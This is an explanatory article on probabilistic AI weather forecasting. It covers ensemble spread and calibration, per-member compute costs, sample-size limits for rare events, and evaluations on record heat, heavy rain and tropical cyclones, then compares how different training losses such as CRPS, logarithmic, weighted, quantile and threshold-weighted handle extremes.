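Forecasters can get an ensemble with less computation by running a finished deterministic AI model several times from slightly altered analyses, as weather centres do with their physics-based models. The first AI ensembles mostly relied on models trained with squared error, and according to Lang and colleagues, the members of these ensembles tend to differ too little from one another.

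Slightly altering the starting state of a physics-based model produces varied forecasts because the small differences grow. A squared-error model has already averaged over much of what could follow from each start. In the flood example, one altered starting state might give 18 mm and another 21 mm, but no member gives 200 mm. An ensemble packed around 19.5 mm has an expected CRPS of about 18, which is twice that of the true distribution and worse than always forecasting 10 mm. A further cause, according to Beucler and colleagues, is that models trained on reanalyses such as ERA5 can have a weak or missing butterfly effect, so small differences at the start fail to grow as they would in the atmosphere.

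Price and colleagues built an ensemble called GenCast-Perturbed for comparison. It has GenCast's network design but makes a deterministic forecast 12 hours ahead, and its members differ because of random changes to the ERA5 starting state. Its members were as blurred one day ahead as they were at 15 days. This fits its training, in which it learned to average over only 12 hours at a time.

GenCast-Perturbed was also consistently overconfident. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the spread of the members matches the typical error of their average, so the ratio of spread to error is close to 1. GenCast's ratio was only slightly below 1, but GenCast-Perturbed's was well below 1, and the actual weather fell near or beyond the edge of its ensemble too often. An overconfident ensemble will leave out extremes more often than it should.

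GenCast-Perturbed matched or beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on CRPS for 82% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, because its good average accuracy made up for its poor spread. The poor spread showed more clearly in regional maximums, where GenCast-Perturbed matched or beat ECMWF's ensemble on only half the comparisons, against 86% for regional averages. GenCast had a better CRPS than GenCast-Perturbed on 99% of the combinations.

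Training on the CRPS doesn't guarantee the right spread either. Bris's ensemble has too little spread, partly because all its members start from the same analysis. Nordhagen and colleagues also found that Bris overfits its five years of regional training data. Its errors are larger on new weather than on the training data, but its spread stays the same, so the spread is too small for new forecasts. AIFS-CRPS has too much spread outside the tropics. It starts from analyses that ECMWF altered to suit the physics-based ensemble, and those alterations appear to be too large for a model with smaller errors.

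### What a member costs

Once trained, a CRPS model needs one run of the network per step, exactly like a deterministic model. A diffusion model needs many. For a 15-day forecast, FGN runs its network 60 times and GenCast runs its own 1,170 times, even though GenCast takes steps twice as long. The developers' figures for a single member are:

| Model | Type | Forecast length | Time per member | Members in main tests |
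|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGN | CRPS | 15 days | Just under 1 minute | 56 |
| FourCastNet 3 | CRPS | 15 days | 1 minute | 50 |
| AIFS-CRPS, 0.25° | CRPS | 15 days | 4 minutes | 50 |
| Bris | CRPS | 3 days | 30 seconds | 30 |
| GenCast | Diffusion | 15 days | 8 minutes | 50 |

Each time is for one AI chip, but the chips differ, and the AIFS-CRPS figure includes reading and writing the data. The FourCastNet 3 paper estimates that one run of ECMWF's physics-based model at 9 km takes about an hour on 96 processors. Nordhagen and colleagues estimate that a member of the physics-based MEPS uses about 2.3 kWh and a Bris member about 5 Wh, about 460 times less. They based this on the chips' maximum power ratings, not measured use.

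In training, though, a diffusion model needs less computation per example than a CRPS model. A CRPS model has to produce at least two members for every example, and training over several forecast steps multiplies that work, while a diffusion model learns from one noisy map at a time. But developers can't easily train a diffusion model over several forecast steps, because each step already involves dozens of runs. HRRRCast's developers instead trained one network to jump 1, 3 or 6 hours ahead, so that longer forecasts need fewer jumps.

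Sampling can also take less compute. *ArchesWeatherGen* (Couairon, Singh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a deterministic model's forecast and uses flow matching, a variant of diffusion, to turn it into realistic samples. The deterministic model, which needs little compute, therefore does much of the forecasting.

Neither diffusion models nor models trained on CRPS are clearly sharper. Price and colleagues found that the detail in GenCast's maps closely matched ERA5, while *FourCastNet 3* reports a build-up of small-scale noise in both GenCast and AIFS-CRPS. FGN has some excess detail at wavelengths of about 100 km. These models now usually produce slightly too much fine variation, whereas models trained on squared error produced far too little. Beucler and colleagues argue that the choice between diffusion and CRPS is only part of what matters, since the network's internal design and the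 treatment of different scales also affect the result. NVIDIA's Atlas can train with either method on the same underlying network.

### What fifty members can miss

An ensemble can be perfectly calibrated and still contain no sign of a rare event, simply because it is too small. If an event has probability *p*, the chance that none of *M* independent members shows it is

$$(1-p)^M$$

If a flood has a 1% chance of occurring, there is about a 60% chance that none of the members of an ideal 50-member ensemble, the usual size, will show it.

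| Chance of the event | Chance that 50 members contain no case | Members needed for a 95% chance of at least one case | Members needed to estimate the chance to within about a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 59 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 2,995 | 99,900 |

In the last column, "within about a tenth" means a standard error of 10% of the true chance. Estimating a risk takes far more members than catching a single case. With 50 members, counting members can only give estimates of 0%, 2%, 4% and so on, so a 1% risk is always estimated as either 0% or at least 2%. The 64 members of WeatherNext 3 barely help, since they would still miss a 1% event 53% of the time.

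This limit applies equally to physics-based ensembles, but it is easier to overcome when each member takes little compute. At one minute per member, 10,000 members take about 167 hours on one chip, or an hour on 167 chips. At GenCast's speed they would take eight times as long. *Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models* (Li, Carver and colleagues, 2024) used diffusion to imitate a physics-based ensemble, and the resulting model can draw thousands of forecasts with little compute.

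A larger ensemble reduces only sampling error. If a network assigns a 3.8% chance to a flood whose true chance is 5%, the estimate from ten thousand members will still be very close to 3.8%.

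## How well probabilistic models predict extremes

To find out whether a model's probabilities for rare events are right, researchers have to compare many of them with what happened.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared how well extreme heat was predicted by the operational versions of two Google models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, and by ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The forecasts were for near-surface temperature at 351,848 land grid points in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead.

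The team set the thresholds in advance, using high percentiles of ERA5 temperatures from 1979 to 2017 for each grid point, month and hour of the day. They counted any value above the corresponding maximum as a record. Their main scores include every forecast, whether or not a record followed, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

### Record heat on land

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. Brier skill is the percentage by which a model improves on the score of a reference forecast, here ECMWF's raw ensemble. The table shows results for record heat three days ahead, except for the last row, which covers all lead times. The "corrected" ensemble is ECMWF's after a simple statistical adjustment.

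| Measure | ECMWF raw | ECMWF corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier skill over the raw ensemble | – | 14% | 21% | **24%** |
| Observed records divided by forecast records | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | **0.97** |
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | **9–16%** | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The threshold-weighted CRPS, which also accounts for how far the temperature went beyond the record, ranks the models in the same order as the Brier skill. Both AI models beat the raw ensemble at every threshold and lead time, and the differences were statistically significant.

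The second row tests tail calibration by comparing the number of records that occurred with the number expected, which is the sum of a model's forecast probabilities. For a well-calibrated model, the two numbers are about equal. Records occurred 48% more often than the raw ensemble's probabilities implied, but 3% less often than WeatherNext 2's implied. A ratio near 1 could still result from errors that cancel, such as forecasting too many records in one region and too few in another.

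Tail calibration also requires the right probabilities for the margin by which a new record exceeds the old one. If the forecasts give a 70% chance that the margin will be below some value, it should be below that value in 70% of cases. For both AI models, the observed share was within 2 percentage points of the forecast probability at every level.

The advantage varied by region. WeatherNext 2's Brier skill was above 30% over Asia, while GenCast was barely better than the raw ensemble for records in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes. For the heatwave of 19 July 2022, ECMWF's forecasts for London narrowed around the wrong temperature as the day approached. The observed temperature was higher than every ensemble member's forecast at both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one, but in Brussels they initially forecast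 temperatures that were too high.

### Missed records and a simple correction

The last row of the table counts records that exceeded every ensemble member's forecast. Even in these cases, some members may have forecast values above the old record, so the ensemble could still have prompted a warning.

Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would miss some records, because records often occur when the weather turns out near the top of what was possible. In the Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.9, when the outcome is three standard deviations above normal, all 50 members of a calibrated ensemble fall below it about 18% of the time. At a correlation of 0.95, the figure is about 11%. The AI ensembles' miss rates are roughly in this range, while the raw ensemble's is far above it.

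Weather services usually correct an ensemble's biases before they issue a forecast. Wessel and colleagues used a common method that replaces the members with a normal distribution:

$$\mu = a + b\,m + \text{seasonal terms}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \gamma + \delta s^2$$

Here *m* and *s*² are the ensemble's mean and variance, and *μ* and *σ*² are the corrected ones. The team estimated the other numbers from forecasts for 2018 and 2019, separately for each grid point and lead time.

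This correction reduced ECMWF's misses to the level of the AI ensembles. But spreading any ensemble's members more widely can reduce its misses, and the corrected ensemble's probabilities added up to 39% more records than occurred. The Brier score penalizes such excess probabilities as well as misses, and the correction improved it by a little over half as much as WeatherNext 2 did. Because the correction adds no information about the coming weather, much of the AI models' lead over the raw ensemble could come from better calibration alone.

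The study also found that HRES, which had performed well on records in the deterministic comparisons, was above the ensemble mean more than 80% of the time on record days. Wessel and colleagues say this is because a single run does not shrink towards the mean. That can't be the whole explanation, because a run equivalent to the other members would be above their mean only about half the time, even on record days. HRES's finer grid may account for some of the difference.

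### When the reference data disagree

ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat for 2022, and ECMWF's operational analyses contain 795,818. Only 317,268 cases appear in both, about 29% of the distinct cases in the two datasets combined. Many of the unmatched cases in one dataset are close in place and time to unmatched cases in the other, but a score computed point by point counts them as different events.

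All the figures in the table use the operational analyses as the truth. Against ERA5, ECMWF's raw ensemble has a better Brier score for records three days ahead, at midnight UTC, but the AI models do better 12 hours later. The AI ensembles miss fewer records whichever dataset is used as the truth.

Most of the AI models' disadvantage when scored against ERA5 comes from records that exist only in the operational analyses. The models gave those records higher probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble did, which improved their scores against the operational analyses but worsened them against ERA5. Google had fine-tuned both models on the operational analyses. In 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5, but was the worst model tested when scored against the operational analyses.

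Part of the AI models' advantage therefore comes from reproducing the reference dataset, including its errors. Wessel and colleagues consider the operational analyses more reliable because they use a newer model, more observations and a finer grid. The researchers also tried a version of the Brier score that treats disagreements between the datasets as random errors. With this version, the AI models scored better whichever dataset the researchers took as the truth, although the method becomes unreliable where the datasets disagree most.

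Weather stations provide a more independent check, though both datasets incorporate their observations. At 5,778 stations, with records defined from each station's own history, the results were:

| | ECMWF raw | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier skill for records, 72 hours ahead | – | 7% | **10%** |
| Brier skill for records, 84 hours ahead | – | 16% | **19%** |
| Records hotter than every member | 62–63% | 50–52% | 50–52% |

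The AI models were still better, but their advantage at 72 hours was less than half what it was when forecasts were compared with the analyses. About half of the station records were hotter than any AI ensemble member predicted, partly because a forecast for a grid cell about 28 km across can't represent every local hot spot. A model that is well calibrated for extremes on a grid may therefore still be poorly calibrated for a particular town.

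The result also covers only one variable and one year. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF halved its ensemble's grid spacing from about 18 km in June 2023, so the current ensemble may do better than the one tested. The paper also gives 2016 to 2022 as the period for the operational fine-tuning of AI models. If that applies to the versions tested on heat, their training included the test year.

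### Heavy rain

Temperature is easier to forecast than rain or wind because it varies smoothly across a map. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, measured how well several ensembles distinguished extreme days from other days in August 2022. The ensembles did worst on rain, followed by near-surface wind, and did worse as the threshold for an extreme rose from the 90th percentile to the 99.5th. *CSU-PCAST* (2025) reports that its AI rain ensemble had a smaller advantage over the main US physics-based ensemble for heavier rain.

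One reason is that ERA5 contains too little heavy rain. Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026), in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, tested how much this matters by training Laxmi, a version of AIFS-CRPS, on satellite-based rainfall data from IMERG. They kept the network design, the CRPS loss and the main ERA5 atmospheric variables, and scored Laxmi against IMERG between 60° south and 60° north.

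Laxmi forecast 68% as many daily rainfall totals above 50 mm as occurred, while AIFS-CRPS and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble each forecast about 30% as many. These percentages compare overall frequencies and don't show whether the rain was forecast in the right places, but Laxmi also did better than AIFS-CRPS on scores that compare each forecast with its outcome. One day ahead, its CRPS was 19% lower and its Brier skill for rain above the 95th percentile was 57% higher.

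Laxmi still forecast the heaviest rain too rarely. It produced totals above 100 mm at 38% of their observed frequency, compared with 17% for ECMWF's ensemble. It produced none above 300 mm, while ECMWF's ensemble produced such totals at about 10% of their observed frequency.

Forecasts of total rainfall from ten storms that reached India show a similar change at high thresholds. The table counts the storms for which each model had the best Brier score:

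| Rain threshold | Laxmi | AIFS-CRPS | ECMWF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mm | **7** | 1 | 2 |
| 250 mm | **5** | 0 | **5** |

Laxmi was trained on the same satellite product that the team used to score it, which gave it an advantage. The choice of rain data also mattered in Africa, where Nath and colleagues scored forecasts against three products. In wet areas, the AI models' lead over ECMWF was about twice as large when scored against IMERG as against the other two. Schmitt and colleagues' experiment shows that the training data cause much of the shortfall relative to IMERG, but IMERG also has errors.

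### Cyclones in the right place with weak winds

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For 53 storms in 2025, it compared operational GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's ensemble.

The track score maps each ensemble's storm positions as probabilities and measures how much probability the map gave to the observed position. It uses the whole ensemble rather than the average, which can lie between two possible tracks when the members split. Of the 41 storms with enough members to score, FGN did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% and GenCast on 78%. The score leaves out members in which the tracking program didn't find the storm, but that happened more often in ECMWF's ensemble than in the AI ones.

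The AI models also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but both underestimated the peaks in ECMWF's analyses at short and intermediate lead times, while the average error of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10%. The AI ensembles had too little spread around the storms, and the actual winds exceeded every member too often, whereas ECMWF's ensemble had too much spread.

The storms were chosen because they became hurricanes, so even a well-calibrated forecast would look somewhat weak, especially since these forecasts began about 12 hours before the first wind report. But ECMWF's ensemble was tested on the same storms, so selection alone doesn't explain why the AI forecasts had weaker winds.

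Smoothing is also an unlikely explanation. GenCast's global maps had about as much fine detail as the analyses, and FGN's had more. The range of peak winds in both models resembled that in ERA5, the source of most of their training data, even though Google had later fine-tuned them on operational analyses, which have stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the ERA5 training still influences the forecasts, but they did not retrain either model to test this.

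The forecast storms were still physically plausible in that stronger winds went with lower central pressure almost as consistently as in the analyses. The rank correlations were −0.83 for FGN, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for the analyses. FGN learned this relationship even though its loss scores wind and pressure separately.

The advantage in track forecasts may not hold for every AI ensemble. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which the US physics-based ensemble had better track scores than the AI ensembles tested.

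### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

Three of the five Atlantic hurricanes in 2025 reached Category 5 (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*). ECMWF's AI model had smaller track errors that season than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, but showed no skill at predicting intensity (Local 10, 2026, *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*).

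*AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction that ECMWF has since developed with the University of Cambridge for the deterministic model. Decision trees and a small neural network, trained on storms from 2016 to 2024, predict the error in AIFS's intensity forecasts. Their inputs are AIFS's forecast of the storm and its surroundings, plus recent estimates of the storm's actual strength. An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, built the system in a few hours under one scientist's direction.

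Allen and colleagues tested it on storms from 2025. The table gives errors in maximum wind, in knots, averaged over lead times from 12 hours to seven days. Google's cyclone model is probabilistic and also learned from observed storm records. The comparison uses the average of its ensemble members.

| | AIFS | AIFS corrected | Google's cyclone model | NHC official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all storms worldwide | 28.9 | 10.8 | **10.2** | – |
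| Average error, North Atlantic and East Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | **10.7** | **10.7** |
| Average error, rapid intensification | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | **20.1** |
| Average bias, rapid intensification | −71.1 | **−19.5** | −23.0 | −19.7 |

The differences in average error between the last three columns are not statistically significant. A deterministic model that blurs a storm's core can therefore still provide much of the information needed to estimate the storm's peak wind, though the observed initial strength also helps.

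Rapid intensification means a storm's maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Even the human forecasters' predictions were about 20 knots too low in these cases, partly because the cases were selected for having strengthened quickly. Scoring only the average of Google's ensemble doesn't show whether its members gave rapid intensification the right probability.

According to NOAA, Google's model predicted the track of Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 about as well as the official forecasts or slightly better, and much better than other individual models. But Allen and colleagues found that every system in their comparison underestimated the storm's peak strength near Jamaica.

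The gap between track and intensity forecasts continued in 2026. Lowry reports that, as of 6 September, Google's model had track errors up to 30% smaller than the NHC's five days ahead. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best.

### How much of the shortfall a distribution removes

Wessel and colleagues show that an AI ensemble can forecast record heat about as often as it occurs in the analyses. Deterministic models tend to forecast too few records, but this result shows that neural networks trained on past weather don't have to. The study did not test a deterministic version of either AI model, so its results can't show how much of the success on record heat comes from the training objective.

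Almeida and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the training objective. They made 50-member ensembles from three deterministic models by altering the starting state, and compared them with the probabilistic AIFS ENS. Their score measures how well forecasts distinguish extreme events from non-events, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. For extreme heat in China one day ahead, GraphCast with simple random alterations scored 0.94 and AIFS ENS scored 0.96. For extreme rain in Pakistan one day ahead, GraphCast's ensembles had the highest score, 0.86.

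Across the whole globe, however, AIFS ENS and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble were better on average. The choice of deterministic model mattered much more than how the team altered its starting state, so the training objective is only one of the differences behind these scores. The deterministic models also had an advantage because they were trained on ERA5, the data used to score the forecasts.

Nath and colleagues applied the isotonic correction to each model's rain forecasts before comparing them. GraphCast, which was trained on squared error, performed about as well over Africa as FGN, and both typically beat ECMWF's ensemble by about 5%. FGN's advantage over ECMWF was statistically significant in more places than GraphCast's, particularly at longer lead times. But the team used only the average of each ensemble, which discards the information about uncertainty in its spread, and their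 scores cover all rainfall, not only extremes.

In both studies, deterministic models had much of the information needed for a probability forecast, and altered starting states or past outcomes could supply the missing probabilities. How much adding probabilities helps with extremes depends on the variable. In Schmitt and colleagues' comparison, the version of AIFS trained on squared error produced daily rain above 100 mm only 4% as often as it occurred. The version trained on the CRPS matched ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in how often it produced days above 50 mm, but both produced less than a third as many of these days as IMERG. Changing the rain data while keeping the same loss more than doubled that share. For cyclones, too, AI ensembles that could represent a full range of outcomes still had weak peak winds, while models trained on observed storm strengths came close to the official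 forecasts.

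## Choosing a loss to fit the decision

A town council deciding whether to put up a flood barrier has little use for the forecast with the smallest average error. It needs to know whether the chance of a flood is high enough to justify the expense. Suppose protection costs *C* and would prevent damage of *L* if the flood came, and the chance of a flood is *p*. Protecting always costs *C*, while waiting costs *pL* on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper when

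$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If the barrier costs 10,000 to put up and would prevent 1,000,000 of damage, the town should put it up whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 1%. In the one-in-twenty flood example, acting costs 10,000 and waiting costs 50,000 on average. But the mean forecast is 19.5 mm and the town floods above 100 mm, so an official who compares those two numbers won't put up the barrier. The mean doesn't pass 100 mm until the chance of a flood reaches about 47%, when waiting costs about 470,000 on average.

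The single number this town needs is the 99th percentile, which is above 100 mm exactly when the chance of more than 100 mm exceeds 1%. Other people need other percentiles. A shopkeeper who could move 20,000 worth of stock upstairs for 2,000 should act only above a 10% chance, so the right number for the shop is the 90th percentile. That is 10 mm, and the shopkeeper is right to wait, because the expected damage is only 1,000. The table shows what each of them pays on average by acting when the forecast is above 100 mm, or, in the last row, by applying the cost-loss rule:

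| Forecast | Town's average cost | Shopkeeper's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (19.5 mm) | 50,000 | **1,000** |
| 90th percentile (10 mm) | 50,000 | **1,000** |
| 99th percentile (200 mm) | **10,000** | 2,000 |
| Full distribution (5% chance of a flood) | **10,000** | **1,000** |

Only the full distribution works for both, because each can compare the same 5% with their own ratio. The rule assumes that people care only about average cost. A town that a single flood would bankrupt has reason to act at an even lower chance.

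### How little the CRPS penalizes a missing flood

A natural approach is to train a model to forecast the full distribution, using a proper scoring rule such as the CRPS. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, explain that any strictly proper score (one whose expected value only the true distribution minimizes) recovers that distribution if the model can represent it and has enough data. Real models rarely reach the true distribution, so the choice of score affects which errors remain.

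An alternative to the CRPS is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. For the day with a true flood chance of 5%, the two scores penalize wrong probabilities like this:

| Stated chance of a flood | Expected CRPS (mm) | Expected logarithmic score | Town's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (true) | 9.03 | 0.199 | 10,000 |
| 2.5% | 9.14 (+1.3%) | 0.208 (+5.0%) | 10,000 |
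| 10% | 9.50 (+5.3%) | 0.215 (+8.4%) | 10,000 |
| 0% | 9.50 (+5.3%) | infinite | 50,000 |

If the true chance of a flood is 5%, the CRPS penalizes forecasts of 0% and 10% equally, because both are off by five percentage points. For the town, the 10% forecast adds no cost, because 5% and 10% are both above its 1% limit, but the 0% forecast multiplies its average cost by five.

The reason lies in how the CRPS adds up errors. Biegert and colleagues give two equivalent descriptions of it, as the Brier score added up over all thresholds and as the quantile loss added up over all percentiles. Take one threshold, and imagine many users who could each lose *L* and whose ratios *C*/*L* are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast gives *q*, only users whose ratios lie between *p* and *q* make the wrong choice. Averaged over everyone, the extra cost is

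$$\frac{L\,(p-q)^2}{2}$$

This is proportional to how much the error worsens the Brier score. The CRPS is therefore a sensible loss for a population in which as many people have a ratio near 50% as near 1%. People who can protect themselves cheaply against a rare disaster are a small part of that population, so their needs have little influence on training.

Once chance variation in the scores is taken into account, the logarithmic score's advantage in detecting a halved chance is much smaller than the fourfold difference in the table's percentages. On independent days like this one, separating a 5% forecast from a 2.5% forecast by two standard errors would take about 1,200 days with the CRPS and about 990 with the logarithmic score. For a true chance of 1% and a forecast of half that, the figures are about 6,300 and 5,100. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026)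 warns more generally that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

Unlike the CRPS, the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for ruling out something that happens, and statisticians disagree about whether this is desirable. Supporters say it makes forecasters consider every possible event, while critics say it leads them to invent tiny probabilities to avoid an infinite loss. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) describe both positions in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*. They also say the CRPS is popular in weather forecasting partly because developers can compute it directly from ensemble members, whereas the logarithmic score needs a probability density, which a list of 50 members doesn't provide.

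### Giving extremes more weight

Many developers try to improve forecasts of extremes by giving errors on them more weight. *OmniCyRisk* (2026) trains a model to forecast the impacts of tropical cyclones on individual counties, using a squared error that counts an underestimate five times as much as an overestimate of the same size. In the flood example, this loss would raise the best single forecast from 19.5 mm to about 50 mm, still only half the amount that floods the town.

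But *OmniCyRisk* measures errors on a logarithmic scale because impacts vary by several orders of magnitude. The logarithm compresses large values. If we measure rain the same way, as log(1 + rain), the best forecast is about 19 mm with the fivefold weight, slightly below the ordinary mean, and about 12 mm without the weight. A heavy penalty on underestimates may therefore only offset the effect of a transformation elsewhere in the loss.

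NOAA's HRRRCast, described in *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), uses a milder weight. More than 90% of its training samples are low-intensity events. For rain and radar reflectivity only, its loss multiplies the squared error by a factor that rises smoothly from 1 for common values to 3 for the rarest. The increase for reflectivity starts at about 20 dBZ, near the lower end of what convective storms produce. The team capped the factor because weights that keep growing can make training unstable or produce unrealistically strong forecasts.

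They report that the weighting improved skill at high thresholds without worsening forecasts of common events. The most intense storms remained difficult to forecast. Over seven months of 2026, a single HRRRCast forecast was better than the physics-based HRRR at 20 dBZ, about equal at 30 dBZ and slightly worse at 40 dBZ. At 45 dBZ, both had almost no skill at placing storms in the right grid cell.

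For probability forecasts, weighting by outcome has a more serious cost. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, set out what happens when developers multiply a proper score by a weight *w*(*y*) that depends on the outcome. If the true density is *g*, the best forecast becomes

$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(x)\,g(x)\,dx}$$

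This is the result for weighted squared error, applied to distributions. With a weight of 3 on floods, the forecast is 13.6% when the true chance is 5%. On a day when the true chance is 0.4%, the forecast is 1.2%, so the town spends 10,000 to avoid an expected loss of 4,000.

The team also tested this on wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations, 48 hours ahead. Their models correct the Met Office's 18-member ensemble by turning it into a smooth distribution, much as the heat study did with ECMWF's. They trained one version on the plain CRPS and another on a CRPS weighted towards high observed winds. On days in the windiest tenth, the weighted version's CRPS was 26% better. Over all days, its Brier score for predicting whether such winds would occur was 18% worse, because its training loss, like the evaluations in the forecaster's dilemma, rewarded forecasting them far too often.

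Repeating extreme cases in the training data has a similar effect, according to the same study. This is a problem for Garg and colleagues' advice to combine losses that emphasize the tails with data that oversamples rare events. Developers can divide the predicted odds by the weight to recover the true odds if they know the weight exactly and the model has learned the exaggerated distribution accurately.

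### Training for one percentile

The quantile loss avoids this problem because the forecast that minimizes it is the chosen percentile. Garg and colleagues suggest training on the 1st and 99th percentiles, and note that this works with any network design. For a town with a 1% ratio and no other use for the forecast, the quantile loss is the most direct solution.

Developers have to choose a percentile before training the network, and a user needs a different one if the harm from forecasting too low, relative to forecasting too high, is different for them. The 99th percentile also doesn't show how bad the worst 1% of outcomes could be. And because only about one outcome in a hundred lies above it, the network has few cases from which to learn where it is.

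A map of 99th percentiles can also combine extremes that could not occur together. If a storm will hit either A or B, but not both, with equal probability, the map shows a full storm at each. Each place gets the right warning, but someone managing a river that drains both would prepare for twice the rain that can fall. A model also couldn't sensibly start its next six-hour step from that map, because the exaggeration would build up.

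Developers can instead keep the full distribution and use an asymmetric score. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020) proposes one for economic forecasts, where a central bank may fear one kind of error more than another. It sums an asymmetric score for yes-or-no events over all thresholds, as the CRPS does with the Brier score. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much more the score penalizes putting too much probability on low values than on high ones.

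The true distribution is the best forecast at every setting of the score, so the setting matters only when choosing among imperfect forecasts. The asymmetry in *OmniCyRisk*'s loss, by contrast, changes what the model should forecast. Iacopini and colleagues used their score to compare forecasts of employment, oil prices and electricity prices, and did not train a weather model on it.

### Counting only what lies above a threshold

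The threshold-weighted CRPS also keeps the true distribution as the best forecast, because its weights don't depend on what happened. For a threshold *t*, it is

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_t = \int_t^\infty \left(P(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y > z\}\right)^2 dz$$

Here *P*(*z*) is the forecast chance of exceeding *z*, and the last term is 1 if the outcome *y* exceeded *z* and 0 otherwise. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues show that the score equals the ordinary CRPS computed after raising all forecast and outcome values below the threshold to the threshold.

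With *t* at 100 mm, understating the town's flood probability by half still worsens the expected score by only 1.3%. The threshold prevents the model from offsetting that error with better forecasts of ordinary rain, but it doesn't increase the proportional penalty.

The threshold-weighted squared error that Biegert and colleagues used for scoring would not help here. It does not depend on how far below the threshold a forecast is, so a network trained on it could forecast anything up to 100 mm for the town.

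On the British wind data, training with the threshold set at each station's 90th percentile improved the threshold-weighted CRPS by about 1.3% on average, and by up to 2.5% in some groups of stations. The ordinary CRPS became about 3.6% worse with a truncated normal distribution (a bell curve cut off at zero) and 2.9% worse with a truncated logistic one. Both distributions have few parameters, so fitting the top of the distribution more closely meant fitting the rest less well.

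Wessel, Ferro and colleagues found two ways to reduce this cost. One is to train on a mixture:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} + \gamma\,\mathrm{twCRPS}_t$$

With *γ* = 20, the truncated normal models kept nearly all of the improvement above the threshold, and overall CRPS worsened by 1.6% instead of 3.6%. Forecasters can also train two models separately and average their probabilities. Giving 60% of the weight to the ordinary model kept most of the benefit, and forecasters can change that share without retraining.

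The method also needs a lot of data. The score improved consistently only when the team pooled data from many stations, and training on single stations helped little. Higher thresholds needed more stations, and every version performed less well near the 99th percentile. Weighting the tails of the CRPS also reduced overall skill somewhat in these tests, though less when the ordinary CRPS stayed in the loss. Garg and colleagues, by contrast, say that this weighting can improve calibration for extremes without sacrificing overall skill.

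*Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) extends the approach to other weight functions and to convolutional neural networks, which can process whole maps. It also examines how the choice of loss affects which family of distributions fits best.

### A penalty for miscalibrated tails

Even a threshold-weighted score depends on both calibration and how informative the forecasts are, so a model can improve its score while its extreme probabilities remain wrong. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues therefore add a direct penalty for tail miscalibration to the CRPS.

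The penalty uses every case in a batch where the outcome exceeded the threshold. For each case, it takes the probability that the forecast placed above the threshold and calculates the share that lies between the threshold and the outcome. If the forecasts have the right shape above the threshold, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The penalty then sorts the shares, multiplies them by the ratio of actual exceedances to the number the forecasts implied, and compares the results with evenly spaced values.

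Suppose wind exceeds the threshold four times, and the sorted shares are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Evenly spaced values would be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. If the forecast probabilities add up to four exceedances, the average gap between the shares and the evenly spaced values is 0.125. If they add up to only two, the shares double and the average gap rises to 0.875. The penalty therefore rises when extremes are stronger or more frequent than forecast.

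The penalty needs both parts. When the team penalized only the shape above the threshold, the shape improved but every other measure became much worse, because the penalty didn't depend on how often the model forecast an extreme. The full penalty is zero for the true distribution, so adding it to a strictly proper score leaves the true distribution as the best forecast, even though neither version of the penalty is a proper score on its own.

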